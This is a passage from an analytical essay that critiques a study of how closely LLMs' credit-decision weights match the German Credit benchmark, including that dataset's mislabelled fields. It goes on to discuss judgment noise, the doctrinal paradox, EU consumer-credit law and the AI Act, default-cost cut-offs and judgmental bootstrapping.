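| Link between cosine and accuracy | r = 0.15 | a correlation that rests on one model |

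The first version gave the regression's accuracy as 75.1% and its AUC as 0.751. The two measures rarely match this closely, so the lower figure may correct a mix-up.

Weller and Barkett have also softened their conclusion. They first called the link between process alignment and accuracy "absent" in the credit data and now call it "unreliable". The new wording is better, because the data could not have shown that there was no link. The correlation of 0.15 came from only 14 combinations of model and condition, and a rough 95% interval runs from −0.41 to 0.63. The baseline figures in the first version were just as fragile. Across the five models the correlation was 0.06, but it rises to 0.88 without GPT-5.4-nano, though four models are also too few to establish a link.

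In the first version, guidance had no consistent effect. Externalisation raised Grok's cosine from −0.229 to 0.176 and GPT-5.4-mini's from 0.060 to 0.224, but it moved the other three models away from the benchmark. Claude Haiku moved furthest, from 0.503 to −0.104. Self-correction lowered the cosine for three of the four models that Weller and Barkett could evaluate.

The fifth was Grok, which had approved 37.5% of applicants at baseline. After Weller and Barkett told it that this was low compared with a historical rate of 70%, it approved 99.5%. They describe this as a model treating a statistic as a decision rule. Because Grok now refused almost no one, its decisions varied too little for a regression to explain.

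### Stable norms and contested norms

Weller and Barkett attribute the contrast between the two studies to the kind of norm involved. The court's weights reflect doctrine that judges have developed and published over decades, so models can learn it from their training data, and guidance can reinforce it. The bank's weights, in their view, mix legitimate signs of risk, such as a loan's size and duration, with social judgments that anti-discrimination law has since partly overruled. A model that matched those weights perfectly might be recognising risk well or reproducing old prejudice.

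They anticipate the objection that they chose the two domains to fit their explanation. They reply that they chose them before seeing the results, for the availability of data, the prominence of the institutions and the differences in structure. They say they would be proved wrong if alignment and accuracy correlated strongly in a domain with clearly contested norms, or did not correlate strongly in one with a legitimate benchmark. They suggest clinical guidelines, hiring rubrics and audit standards as further tests, and the revised version acknowledges that two organisations can't show how common either pattern is.

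It is good practice to name the results that would refute an explanation, but the first of these tests has little to do with whether a norm is contested. Suppose the online lender refused nearly all tenants, a policy many people would object to. A model that marked tenants down would match the lender's decisions more often than one that ignored housing, so weights and accuracy would correlate strongly across a range of models, however objectionable the policy was.

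The same holds more generally under the lens model equation, where agreement depends on how closely the weights match, whatever those weights are. For example, suppose a regression can predict a benchmark with 71.5% accuracy, and a model applies its own weights consistently and approves half the applicants. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, and if the model shares nothing with the benchmark beyond the coded cues, a matching term of 0.8 implies that the model's accuracy is about 67%. The accuracy falls to 60% at a matching term of 0.5, 54% at 0.2, and 50% at zero.

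If the models' weights barely match the benchmark, accuracy should be close to 50%. If none of the models matches it well, the degree of match also varies little between models, so its correlation with accuracy will be weak and unstable. In the court study, the baseline cosines ranged from −0.211 to 0.844, which was wide enough for a strong correlation to appear. The correlation of 0.85 is evidence that the method works, but it doesn't reflect anything special about courts.

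The arithmetic also makes the first version's credit figures look odd. GPT-5.4-nano had a cosine of 0.499 with the benchmark and approved half the applicants, so it should have got about 60% right, but it got 44.2%. Erratic decisions can't explain this, because the first version lists AUCs of 0.882 to 0.961 for the five models. These AUCs only make sense as a measure of how well each regression predicted the model's own choices, and values this high mean the models followed their weights closely. Correlated cues can pull the matching term away from the cosine and might explain some of the gap. The revised cosines are near zero and fit the accuracies much better.

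A contested norm could explain why the models' weights were so far from the benchmark, but the dataset's documentation suggests two simpler explanations.

### The label records repayment

Weller and Barkett describe the dataset as a German bank's credit decisions from the 1990s. The UCI Machine Learning Repository received the data in 1994, but the loans date from 1973 to 1975. The documentation for the repository's corrected release, *South German Credit* (2019), defines the label as whether the borrower complied with the credit contract. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data that fairness researchers use, confirms this. "Good" borrowers paid every instalment on time, and "bad" ones range from late payers to defaulters. Everyone in the data had received a loan.

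The bank therefore lent in all 1,000 cases. Policy capturing needs both approvals and refusals, so no regression on these files can recover the weights the bank's credit officers gave each cue. Weller and Barkett estimated the other side of Brunswik's lens, which is how each cue related to repayment among people the bank had already accepted. A model that departs from those weights departs from the pattern in borrowers' later repayment, and the bank's norm might have been quite different.

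This undermines the claim that the benchmark may encode the officers' discrimination, at least in the way Weller and Barkett suggest. The bank's preferences affected the data by determining who got into it, but that effect can favour the group the bank discriminated against. Suppose the bank demanded stronger finances from foreign workers than from Germans. The foreign workers it accepted would tend to be safer borrowers and might repay more often. If the recorded cues did not fully capture their stronger finances, a regression on repayment would count being a foreign worker in an applicant's favour.

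It also changes the meaning of Grok's overcorrection. The 70% that Weller and Barkett presented as the historical rate is the share of good borrowers in the sample, and its compilers deliberately included extra bad ones. The bank had approved all 1,000 people in the sample, so Grok, which approved 99.5%, came closer to the bank's actual decisions than any other model in the study.

### Wrong labels in the files

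The second problem is that the 1994 release describes many borrowers incorrectly. The statistician Ulrike Grömping traced the errors in a 2019 report that accompanies the corrected release. One of them concerns the state of the borrower's current account, which both releases store as one of four codes:

| Code | Meaning in the 1994 release | Corrected meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0 marks | no account |
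| 2 | 0 to under 200 marks | below 0 marks |
| 3 | at least 200 marks, or salary paid in for a year | 0 to under 200 marks |
| 4 | no account | at least 200 marks |

Raco, in *Mitigating Credit Risk in Banking*, counts 394 borrowers with code 4 for checking account status. They had the healthiest accounts in the data, but the 1994 release lists them as having no checking account. According to *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021), 88.3% of the people listed under "no checking account" were good borrowers, compared with 70% of the whole sample. Credit history is also mislabelled. In the 1994 release, the highest code means a "critical account" or credits elsewhere, whereas Raco, following Grömping's corrections, groups the same 293 borrowers with those who had no problems at the bank.

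Errors like these do little harm in ordinary machine learning, because the software uses only the codes and fits the link between code 4 and repayment. A language model relies on the wording, so if an applicant is described as having no current account and a critical credit history, a sensible model will mark the applicant down, and in this dataset it will often be wrong. Even without any dispute about values, its weights on very important cues will run in the opposite direction to the benchmark's, and its accuracy will fall towards 50% or below.

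The same error appears in other research. *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (2024) uses a prompt stating that applicants with no checking account "surprisingly" tend to be good risks. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* advises against using the 1994 release for work on explaining models' decisions, because its wrong descriptions lead to counterintuitive explanations.

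Weller and Barkett cite the 1994 release. If their profiles kept its descriptions, miscoding could account for much of the baseline mismatch. It might also explain why guidance had erratic effects, since models following the "bank policy" would have had to favour applicants whose profiles made them look risky. Rerunning the study with the corrected descriptions would take little work, because the borrowers and the label stay the same. A substantial rise in the cosines would suggest that the mismatch came from the descriptions rather than from contested norms.

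### Protected attributes

Three of the cues are attributes that modern anti-discrimination law protects: age, a combined entry for sex and marital status, and whether the borrower is a foreign worker. In the revised version, guidance moved the models' weights on legitimate cues towards the benchmark, but not their weights on the protected attributes. Weller and Barkett suggest that models have learned not to use such attributes, and that this training competes with the policy in the prompt. The finding matters to any lender that expects a model to follow its manual exactly, though whether models are unable to adopt a norm or refuse to is a separate question.

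Miscoding explains less here, because a model told to give sex and marital status a moderate weight could have done so even if the entries were wrong. But the errors do make two of the three cues poor tests. One code for sex and marital status covers both single men and women who are or have been married, so nobody can recover a borrower's sex from it. The foreign-worker entry has its two values swapped, which makes more than 95% of the borrowers appear to be foreign workers. Any weight on that cue depends on the fewer than 50 people in the full dataset who differ from the rest, so a real change in the weight would be hard to detect. Age is a plain number and has neither problem, so it is the cleanest test of whether models resist using a protected attribute.

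The evidence that models deliberately avoid these cues is mixed. The first version reports how much importance Claude Haiku gave each cue in individual cases. Haiku did not mention age in 34.5% of cases or sex and marital status in 36.8%, although the benchmark gave both cues a medium weight, which suggests avoidance. But it rated foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases, when the benchmark gave it a low weight, and a model avoiding protected attributes would be unlikely to do that.

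These ratings must describe what Haiku wrote, because they vary from case to case and include "not mentioned", while a weight fitted to its decisions is a single number for the whole set of cases. Weller and Barkett leave it to future work to test whether what a model writes matches its fitted weights, so Haiku may have used age even in cases where it did not mention age.

### Calibration and audit

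Weller and Barkett propose two uses for their method. Where an organisation's norm is legitimate and well specified, they recommend calibration, which means measuring how far a model's weights are from the organisation's and using guidance to close the gap. Where the norm is contested, they recommend an audit. The auditor estimates the model's weights to see which cues it relies on, and compares them with the organisation's weights without requiring the model to match them.

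The case for audits holds despite the problems with the credit data. The European Union's AI Act classes consumer credit scoring as high-risk, and Weller and Barkett argue that regulators' guidance concentrates on outcomes such as accuracy and differences between groups. Two systems could do equally well on those measures even if only one gave weight to an applicant's nationality. Policy capturing can detect this difference from the systems' decisions, without access to their internals.

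Weller and Barkett say that an audit's benchmark must be informative but need not be legitimate. The auditor still has to know what the benchmark measures. Comparing a model with repayment records shows whether the model weighs evidence in a way that predicts repayment. The auditor needs the lender's own decisions, including the applications it refused, to find out whether the model weighs evidence as the lender does.

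## Whether an organisation has a single decision norm

The second premise of the argument against a single target is that an organisation often has no single decision norm. Whether that is true depends partly on what "the organisation's norm" means. For example, if a lender has kept records of all its decisions, including refusals, and an analyst has estimated the weights behind them, it is still unclear whether those weights are the lender's norm.

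### Four things the phrase can mean

An organisation's decision norm could be the pattern in its past decisions, its written policy, the judgment its responsible people would endorse on reflection, or what the law requires of it. These can lead to four different decisions on the same application. A freelance translator applies to the savings bank for a €10,000 loan over five years. Her file contains two years of good accounts and shows her income but not her living costs.

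| Meaning of "the norm" | What it implies here | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Past decisions | Branch staff have refused nearly every freelancer with less than three years of accounts | Refuse |
| Written policy | The manual asks for two years of accounts and affordable instalments, and she has both | Lend €10,000 |
| Judgment on reflection | The head of credit notices that half her income comes from one client and would lend less | Lend €6,000 |
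| Law | The bank must assess her expenses before it lends | No loan until she documents them |

Each candidate has strengths and weaknesses. Past decisions are numerous and reflect what staff know but never wrote down, as well as their habits and mistakes. Management has approved the manual, but its writers could not foresee every case, and practice drifts away from it, much as the Scottish doctors in the prescribing study departed from their guidelines. The head of credit's considered view is probably closest to what the bank wants, but she can't study every file, and a colleague might reach a different view after just as much thought. The law binds the bank whatever the other three imply, but it leaves a lot open.

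Someone who sets up a model for the bank can choose between its written policy and its actual practice without noticing. Kaltenpoth and Müller treat the adopting organisation as one principal, yet in their process a data scientist gathers requirements from several stakeholders and then determines the task. They add that most organisations prefer to build training data from their own documents or from human demonstrations. Documents mostly contain the written policy and demonstrations contain the practice, so choosing the type of data also means choosing a norm.

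### What the law asks of a lender

In the European Union, the consumer credit rules bear most directly on the lending decision. Article 18 of *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) requires lenders to assess creditworthiness thoroughly before any credit agreement, "in the interest of the consumer", to prevent irresponsible lending and over-indebtedness. The European Parliament explains in its summary of the directive that the assessment should use relevant and accurate information on income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and that social networks don't count as an external source. A negative assessment restricts lending, according to *Consumers to get much-needed extra protections when taking out a loan* (2022), a statement by the European consumers' organisation BEUC. Member states must apply these rules from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ CCD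 II* (2023).

The directive excludes some norms that a lender might otherwise adopt. A lender that cared only about profit might approve a borrower who would keep up with high interest payments by going without heating, but a lender assessing the loan in the consumer's interest should not. Article 18 doesn't specify how much seven months in a job should count against an applicant, though, so the savings bank and the online lender could both comply and still disagree about her.

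The EU's AI Act regulates the scoring system. The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include one that turns a person's payment behaviour and income into a score to support a consumer credit decision. A credit agency's score counts too, even if another company uses it to make the decision. A system that only helps applicants complete the form is not high-risk, and neither is one that handles complaints about loan decisions without reassessing creditworthiness.

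One reason for the strict classification, given in a recital reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, is that such systems may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination. EU legislators were therefore wary of using past lending decisions to guide future ones, which is awkward for a lender that wants its model to learn from them.

The high-risk rules for credit scoring do not apply until 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets this date, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms it. If a private lender puts a system into service before then, the rules will cover it only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Weller and Barkett summarise the duties as conformity assessments, transparency and human oversight. These duties concern how companies build and supervise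 a system but do not determine which applicants should get a loan. For a lender, the law therefore limits the other three candidates without replacing them.

### How much employees differ

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, collected evidence that employees often don't decide alike, which makes a record of past decisions a less convincing target. They use "noise" to mean variation between judgments that ought to agree, such as when two doctors give identical patients different diagnoses.

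Their best-known example is an experiment at an insurance company. In an interview printed in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), Kahneman said the researchers constructed realistic, routine cases, such as insuring a financial firm against fraud. About 50 specialists who did this work every day read a case and put a dollar value on it. The researchers then picked two underwriters at random and divided the difference between their premiums by the average. Premiums of $7,250 and $12,750, for example, differ by 55%.

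That was in fact the median difference between underwriters, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021). Claims adjusters setting payouts for identical claims differed by a median of 43%. When Kahneman and his co-authors asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected in expert judgments, the median answer was 10%, which would mean premiums of about $9,500 and $10,500. One senior executive estimated that noise in underwriting cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

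Insuring a financial firm takes more judgment than approving a small consumer loan, so loan officers may well differ less than these underwriters did. But the executives' guesses were so far off that a lender should measure how much its loan officers differ before training a model on their decisions.

### What a model learns from a pooled record

Suppose the savings bank has two branches that receive equal numbers of similar applicants. The north branch looks only at income and the south branch only at savings, and each approves anyone above average on its measure. A regression on the pooled decisions will give income and savings equal weight, although nobody at the bank weighs them equally.

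If the two cues are uncorrelated and normally distributed, the pooled rule disagrees with each branch on 25% of files, so it matches 75% of the record. No model can do better unless it knows which branch handled each file, because the branches disagree on half of all files and the recorded answers to those are evenly split. An analyst who saw the 75% might blame the remaining 25% on careless staff, even though both branches followed their own rules perfectly.

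Real staff are also careless, which makes the record harder to interpret. strategy+business lists three types of noise from the book that correspond roughly to terms used for decision norms. Level noise is a difference in people's average responses, as when one officer is stricter than another with every applicant, and it resembles a difference in cut-off. Pattern noise is a difference in how people respond to particular cases, which different weights would produce. Occasion noise is one person's inconsistency from day to day. The insurer's 55% combines all three, since any of them could cause a gap between two people's premiums for the same case.

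A lender could separate random inconsistency from stable differences by having officers score the same files twice, some weeks apart, without telling them about the repetition. With invented results:

| Two scores for the same file | Average squared difference |
|---|---|
| Same officer, two occasions | 20 |
| Two officers in the same team | 26 |
| Two officers in different teams | 50 |

An officer's own inconsistency accounts for 20 of the 50 points in the last row. Stable differences between colleagues in a team add 6, and differences between teams add the remaining 24.

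Only the stable differences are evidence against a single norm. If people share a rule but apply it erratically, a model that learned their average would be useful, for the same reason that fitted weights outperformed the judges in the meta-analysis. But averaging across teams with different rules produces a compromise like the pooled rule above. The noise audit is therefore strong evidence that a pooled record can mislead, but weaker evidence that organisations have several norms, because its headline figures don't show how much of the variation was stable, and the insurer presumably wanted one price for each policy.

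### A committee that disagrees with itself

A bank could try to overcome differences between officers by having a committee vote. But a committee can hold inconsistent views even when every member is consistent. Suppose the bank's policy is to approve a loan if the applicant has sufficient income and a clean record. Three members vote on an applicant who earns €2,200 a month and once paid an instalment late, several years ago:

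| | Sufficient income? | Clean record? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Cem | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The committee finds by two votes to one that her income is sufficient, and by the same margin that her record is clean. Under its policy, anyone who meets both conditions should get a loan, but the committee rejects her application by two votes to one.

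Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and legal scholars call it the doctrinal paradox. *The doctrinal paradox* (2018) describes two ways to resolve it. In conclusion-based voting, the members vote only on the loan, and the applicant is refused. In premise-based voting, they vote on each condition and the results determine the decision, so she gets the loan against the wishes of two members. *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) traces the problem to a US Supreme Court case, *Arizona v. Fulminante*. A majority of the judges accepted each premise, and all the judges accepted the legal rule linking the premises to a conclusion, but a majority rejected the conclusion.

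A cleverer voting rule would not remove the problem. List and Pettit, in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no procedure for linked questions like these can meet four demands at once:

- it works for any combination of opinions, as long as each member is consistent;
- it counts all members equally;
- it settles every question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question;
- it always produces a complete and consistent set of answers.

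Premise-based voting violates the third demand because the committee never votes on the loan itself. Letting the chair decide everything violates the second.

Which procedure suits a bank depends on the mistakes it most wants to avoid. Suppose each member judges each condition correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. If an applicant meets both conditions, premise-based voting approves her 80% of the time and conclusion-based voting 70%. If she meets only one, premise-based voting wrongly approves her 9% of the time and conclusion-based voting 7%. A bank that loses far more on a default than it earns on a good loan might reasonably prefer conclusion-based voting, the stricter procedure.

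The two procedures agree on most applicants in this example, and they would probably agree more often in a real committee, because its members read the same file and tend to make the same mistakes. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) says it is unclear whether the paradox is a significant concern in practice. For a lender, the paradox probably matters most in borderline files, where the lender also most needs to know its own norm.

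### What a model would learn from the committee's outcomes

Suppose the committee votes only on the loan, and the bank trains a model on the results. Ana and Ben consider €2,000 a month sufficient, while Cem wants €2,500. Ana and Cem forgive one old late payment, while Ben doesn't. Four applicants then fare as follows:

| Monthly income | Late payments | Ana | Ben | Cem | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
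| €2,600 | none | approve | approve | approve | approve |
| €2,600 | one | approve | refuse | approve | approve |
| €2,200 | none | approve | approve | refuse | approve |
| €2,200 | one | approve | refuse | refuse | refuse |

A model trained on the last column would learn that a higher income makes up for a late payment and that a spotless record makes up for a lower income. No member believes this; each treats income and record as separate requirements, as the bank's policy does. The model could match all four outcomes and still have learned a trade-off that results only from counting the votes.

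The bank would also struggle to explain the refusal in the last row. It can't truthfully write that the committee found the applicant's income or record insufficient, because the committee found both sufficient. If the bank recorded the votes on each condition, a developer could see how they led to the refusal. From the outcomes alone, a developer can't tell which voting procedure the committee used, except in the rare files where the procedures give different results.

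### Knowledge that staff cannot write down

Weller and Barkett doubt that an organisation can write everything into its policy, which might otherwise solve these problems by letting a model follow the text. They cite Michael Polanyi's *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). Polanyi argued that people have tacit knowledge, meaning that they know more than they can tell. For example, someone can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say which features gave it away.

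An experienced loan officer may sense that a business plan is unrealistic before she can say why. If her manager asks for the rule, she may offer something like "the costs look too round", which works for this plan but would be wrong for many others. Written rules also need interpretation. An officer applying a rule that requires "sufficient income" has to judge whether a freelancer's variable earnings qualify, and a further rule about variable earnings would need interpreting too. At some point the bank has to rely on staff who already know how it does things.

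Tacit knowledge can sometimes be measured. Policy capturing can recover weights that an officer could not have stated, as long as the analyst has coded the cues she relies on. Weller and Barkett suggest that tacit knowledge may be one reason guidance failed to bring models close to the benchmark in the bank study, although wrong labels in the files could also explain that failure.

The unwritten part of an organisation's norm may not deserve copying. A loan officer's feeling about a business plan may come from twenty years of watching businesses fail, or it may be a reaction to the applicant's accent, and she might not know which. The Consumer Credit Directive calls for relevant and accurate information on the applicant's finances. A hunch that nobody can trace to such information is hard to defend as part of a lender's norm, even if it has often turned out right.

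### Whether procedures settle the norm

Defenders of the single target can reasonably reply that organisations expect their members to disagree, so they have procedures for settling the organisation's position. Managers sign off policies, appeals correct decisions that depart from them, and precedents settle how to treat similar cases. A company that signs a contract half its directors opposed is still taken to have a position on it. Some philosophers go further and speak of group agency, the idea that an organisation can form its own judgments through its procedures, even if few of its members share them. *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* fits this idea when it separates the inferences of the individual judges in *Arizona v. Fulminante* from those the court makes collectively.

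Precedent can produce such a judgment. Suppose the credit committee considers the four applicants above one at a time. In March it approves the one with €2,200 and no late payments, which establishes that €2,200 is enough. In May it approves the one with €2,600 and one late payment, which establishes that one late payment is acceptable. In July the applicant with €2,200 and one late payment applies. If the committee follows its precedents, it has to approve her, although Ben and Cem would both refuse. The committee then has a norm that most of its members reject, and it can explain every decision it has made.

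Binding procedures can also reduce disagreement. According to strategy+business, American judges had given very different sentences for similar crimes before the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 led to mandatory ranges, and the variation then dropped significantly. In 2005 the Supreme Court turned the ranges into recommendations, and the disparity doubled. The written norm evidently did much less to bring judges closer together once they were free to depart from it. A lender whose manual is advisory should expect its officers to differ for the same reason.

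The reply refutes the claim that an organisation has no norm whenever its staff disagree, but it is weaker on questions that no procedure has addressed. Appeals produce rulings on only some decisions, because a refused applicant may complain but someone who got a loan against the bank's policy has no reason to. Sign-off determines who decides but not how that person weighs the evidence, and two managers with the same authority may differ as much as the insurer's underwriters did. Precedents guide later decisions only if somebody records the reasons, and a typical loan file may contain little more than the cues and the outcome.

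According to the European Parliament's summary of the Consumer Credit Directive, consumers can obtain human intervention from the lender whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing. If the model follows the manual and the officer who steps in follows branch practice, the decision an applicant receives may depend on whether she asked for a person. The bank would have to decide whether the manual or branch practice is official before it could say that the model or the officer had made a mistake.

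The second premise therefore holds in a narrower form. An organisation can have a single official norm on the questions its procedures have settled. A developer should take that norm from the rulings and the reasons behind them, because the pooled record also contains every departure from it. On other questions, the organisation has only candidate norms. For example, the savings bank has no official norm for the freelance translator until someone with authority chooses between the manual's two years of accounts and the branches' three. A developer who trains a model on either standard before then makes that choice for the bank.

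## When different weights reflect values, circumstances or mistakes

The third premise of the argument against a single target is that some differences between decision norms are legitimate. A sceptic could reply that the savings bank and the online lender both want borrowers who will repay, so at most one of them can be right about how much seven months in a job should count. Whether the sceptic is right depends on why the lenders differ. There are four main possibilities:

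| Source of the difference | Example | Where it appears in the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Costs attached to errors | One lender can absorb a default more easily | Mainly the cut-off |
| Population served | One lends to salaried staff, the other to seasonal workers | The weights |
| Constraints on evidence | The law bars one lender from using a cue | A missing cue, and the weights of related cues |
| Error | One lender wrongly believes that tenants default more often | Anywhere |

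The reasons Weller and Barkett gave for differences between lenders' policies cover every source of difference in the table except error. Error is also the only source that a lender should always want a model to correct.

### The cost of a default

Suppose a lender gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 4 from a default. If the probability of default is $p$, its expected gain from approving is $(1-p) - 4p = 1 - 5p$, which is positive when $p$ is below 0.2. A lender that loses only 1 from a default expects $1 - 2p$ and approves below 0.5. In general, a lender that gains $G$ and loses $L$ should approve when

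$$p < \frac{G}{G+L}$$

The two lenders give different answers to an applicant with a 30% chance of default, although they agree on every fact in her file. The five-to-one cost rule that Hofmann (1994) published with the *German Credit dataset* sets the highest acceptable chance of default at one in six.

If both lenders hold the same beliefs, they use identical weights to estimate the log odds of repayment from the cues. The stricter lender approves when the weighted sum exceeds $\log 4$, or about 1.39, and the other when it exceeds 0. Only the constant differs, as it did between Lenders A and C. A single model that predicts default well could therefore serve both, as long as each lender supplied its own costs.

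Costs can also affect weights if they vary between applicants. Suppose a lender loses 1 when a homeowner defaults, because it recovers most of its money, but loses 4 when a tenant does. It should approve homeowners whose probability of default is below 0.5 and tenants whose probability is below 0.2. A regression on its decisions would find a weight on housing even if homeowners and tenants defaulted equally often. An analyst who had only the decisions might conclude that the lender held a false belief about tenants. Asking the lender for its estimated probabilities would show whether it did.

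Values also affect weights when a decision serves several goals. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a dispute that began in 1974, when the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets. The police said these bullets would stop an attacker more reliably, while opponents said they would cause worse injuries. Both sides argued about particular bullets, so they mixed up what a bullet should do with what each bullet did. The researchers Hammond and Adelman separated the two questions by having policymakers name the qualities that mattered and ballistics experts rate each bullet on them. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the qualities equally and found a bullet that stopped attackers better than the existing one and was less likely to injure people. The city council accepted it.

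All but eight of the bullets were worse than some other bullet on both stopping power and harm. Anyone who preferred a bullet outside those eight was making a mistake, whatever their values. The choice among the eight depended on how much an injury matters, and ballistics experts have no special authority on that. Similarly, a lender's analysts can estimate how many borrowers will default, but management has to decide how much a default matters. Management's answer isn't automatically legitimate. A lender that minded a default more when the borrower was foreign would be discriminating, even if its estimates were perfect.

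### The people who apply

A cue can predict default in one population and not in another. Suppose the savings bank lends to salaried staff and a lender in a ski resort lends to seasonal workers, with these default rates:

| | Less than a year in the job | A year or more |
|---|---|---|
| Salaried staff | 24% | 6% |
| Seasonal workers | 12% | 12% |

A savings bank's salaried applicants may still be on probation if their jobs are new, whereas a resort lender's seasonal workers routinely change jobs every few months. If both lenders gain 1 from repayment and lose 4 from default, the savings bank should refuse applicants with new jobs and the resort lender should ignore how new the job is. The savings bank would lose 0.20 on average on each extra loan if it accepted these applicants, and the resort lender would give up 0.40 on average for each one it refused.

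The sceptic can accept this and still defend a single target, because both lenders approve applicants whose probability of default is below 20%. One model could apply that rule for both if its data identified seasonal workers. Without that information, and with equal numbers of newly employed applicants from each population, the model would approve them all because their average default rate is 18%. That would include the salaried staff on whom the savings bank loses money.

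To find out whether two lenders' weights differ because their customers differ or because one lender is mistaken, an analyst can try each lender's weights on the other's repayment records. If each set of weights predicts repayment best for its own lender's customers, the difference in customers explains the difference in weights. If one set predicts better for both groups, the other lender should probably change its norm.

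### The evidence a lender may use

Laws and internal policies can also forbid the use of cues that would help predict repayment, such as age, sex and nationality, which appear in the German credit files.

Removing a cue can change the best weights on the cues that remain. Suppose three standardised cues predict a risk score in an ordinary linear regression, with weights of 2 for income, 1 for savings and 1 for time in the job. Savings and income correlate at 0.8, and time in the job is unrelated to both. If a lender is not allowed to use savings, the best weight on income rises to $2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.8$, because income also carries some of the information in savings. The weight on time in the job stays at 1. Two lenders with the same beliefs, costs and customers should therefore weigh income differently if only one is allowed to use savings.

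This effect also limits what a ban can achieve. If postcode correlates with nationality, a lender that drops nationality and refits its model may shift part of nationality's weight to postcode. The new postcode weight can defeat the purpose of the law even if it is the most accurate one available.

### The case for accuracy

A serious objection to pluralism about evidence is that where outcomes can show who is right, as loan repayments can, a model should aim for accuracy rather than follow the organisation's habits. If tenants repay as often as homeowners, the model should not defer to the savings bank's traditional suspicion of tenants.

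Research on judgmental bootstrapping supports the objection. Bootstrapping replaces an expert with the weights that policy capturing finds in the expert's own judgments. Dawes compared this approach with several others across five studies. The table shows how closely each method's predictions correlated with the outcome:

| Prediction | Judges | Model of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on outcomes |
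|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

The model of the judges beat the judges every time, which fits the evidence that people apply their weights inconsistently. But random weights did about as well, as long as each cue counted in the right direction, and equal weights beat the judges' own weights in all five studies. Dawes concluded that experts are good at choosing cues and knowing whether each counts for or against, but much worse at combining them. This complicates process alignment, because copying an organisation's weights exactly may mean copying the part of the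 work its experts do least well.

In a lending study that Dawes discusses, Libby gave 43 loan officers five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and asked which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right 74% of the time on average, and models of their judgments were right 72% of the time. This was the only published exception to the success of bootstrapping that Dawes knew of. Goldberg then rescaled the ratios, many of which were very skewed, and found that 72% of the models beat the officers they were based on. Predictions from the ratio of assets to liabilities alone were right for 80% of the firms, and only 9 of the 43 officers did better.

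Later evidence suggests smaller gains for experts. In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) pooled 35 studies covering 52 tasks. The fitted model beat the judges in 42 tasks and raised the correlation with the outcome by 0.07 on average. The gain was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.10. In a subset of the studies, correcting for measurement error and similar problems gave a larger overall gain of 0.23. For the Scottish doctors in the prescribing study, the fitted weights matched the guidelines slightly less well than the doctors' own decisions did. Bootstrapping may still be useful when a lender enters a market where it has no repayment records. In *Improving out-of-population prediction*, Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study both bootstrapping and giving people a model's assistance for predictions of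 this kind.

The objection is right about factual mistakes, but accuracy can't fully replace the organisation's norm. Even with a perfectly accurate estimate that an applicant has a 30% chance of default, a lender's decision to approve the loan depends on its costs.

Accuracy may also not be enough to choose one set of weights. Suppose the cues used by Lenders A and B are uncorrelated, and equal weights predict repayment best, with a correlation of 0.40. Each lender's own weights would reach 0.38, yet the two lenders would still disagree on 20% of applicants. Both could predict slightly better with equal weights, but it would take a great many loans to show the improvement.

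Outcome records can be misleading. Lenders see outcomes only for the people they accept, and Dawes notes that selection tends to make the cues negatively correlated. For example, someone with a low income gets a loan only if her savings are high. Different weights therefore produce much less similar predictions among accepted borrowers than among all applicants. Judgments can also be self-fulfilling. Dawes mentions a waiter who expects a poor tip, gives worse service and is tipped poorly. A lender that charges risky-looking borrowers more interest could likewise cause some of the defaults it predicted.

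A lender can reduce the first of these problems by approving a small random share of the applicants just beyond its cut-off. If a repaid loan gains 1 and a default loses 4, lending to someone with a 22% chance of default loses 0.10 on average, which may be worth it to find out whether the estimate was right.

### Whether evidence permits more than one conclusion

Philosophers disagree about whether two people can rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence even when no values are involved. Jackson and LaFore, in *Permissivism, Underdetermination, and Evidence*, define permissivism as the view that this is sometimes possible. The opposing view, uniqueness, holds that a body of evidence allows at most one rational attitude to any claim, whether that attitude is a belief or a credence (a degree of confidence, such as 0.7).

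Defenders of uniqueness say that if the same file made it rational to believe either that a borrower will repay or that she won't, something irrelevant to the truth would have to settle which one a lender believed, and the lender could switch between the two at will without learning anything new. Permissivists reply that people assess evidence by standards, and that more than one set of standards can be reasonable. A lender with a settled set of standards, they say, cannot switch at will. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, adds that uniqueness demands implausible precision, because it implies that there is an exact number of black ravens, perhaps 28, that someone has to see before it is rational to believe that all ravens are black.

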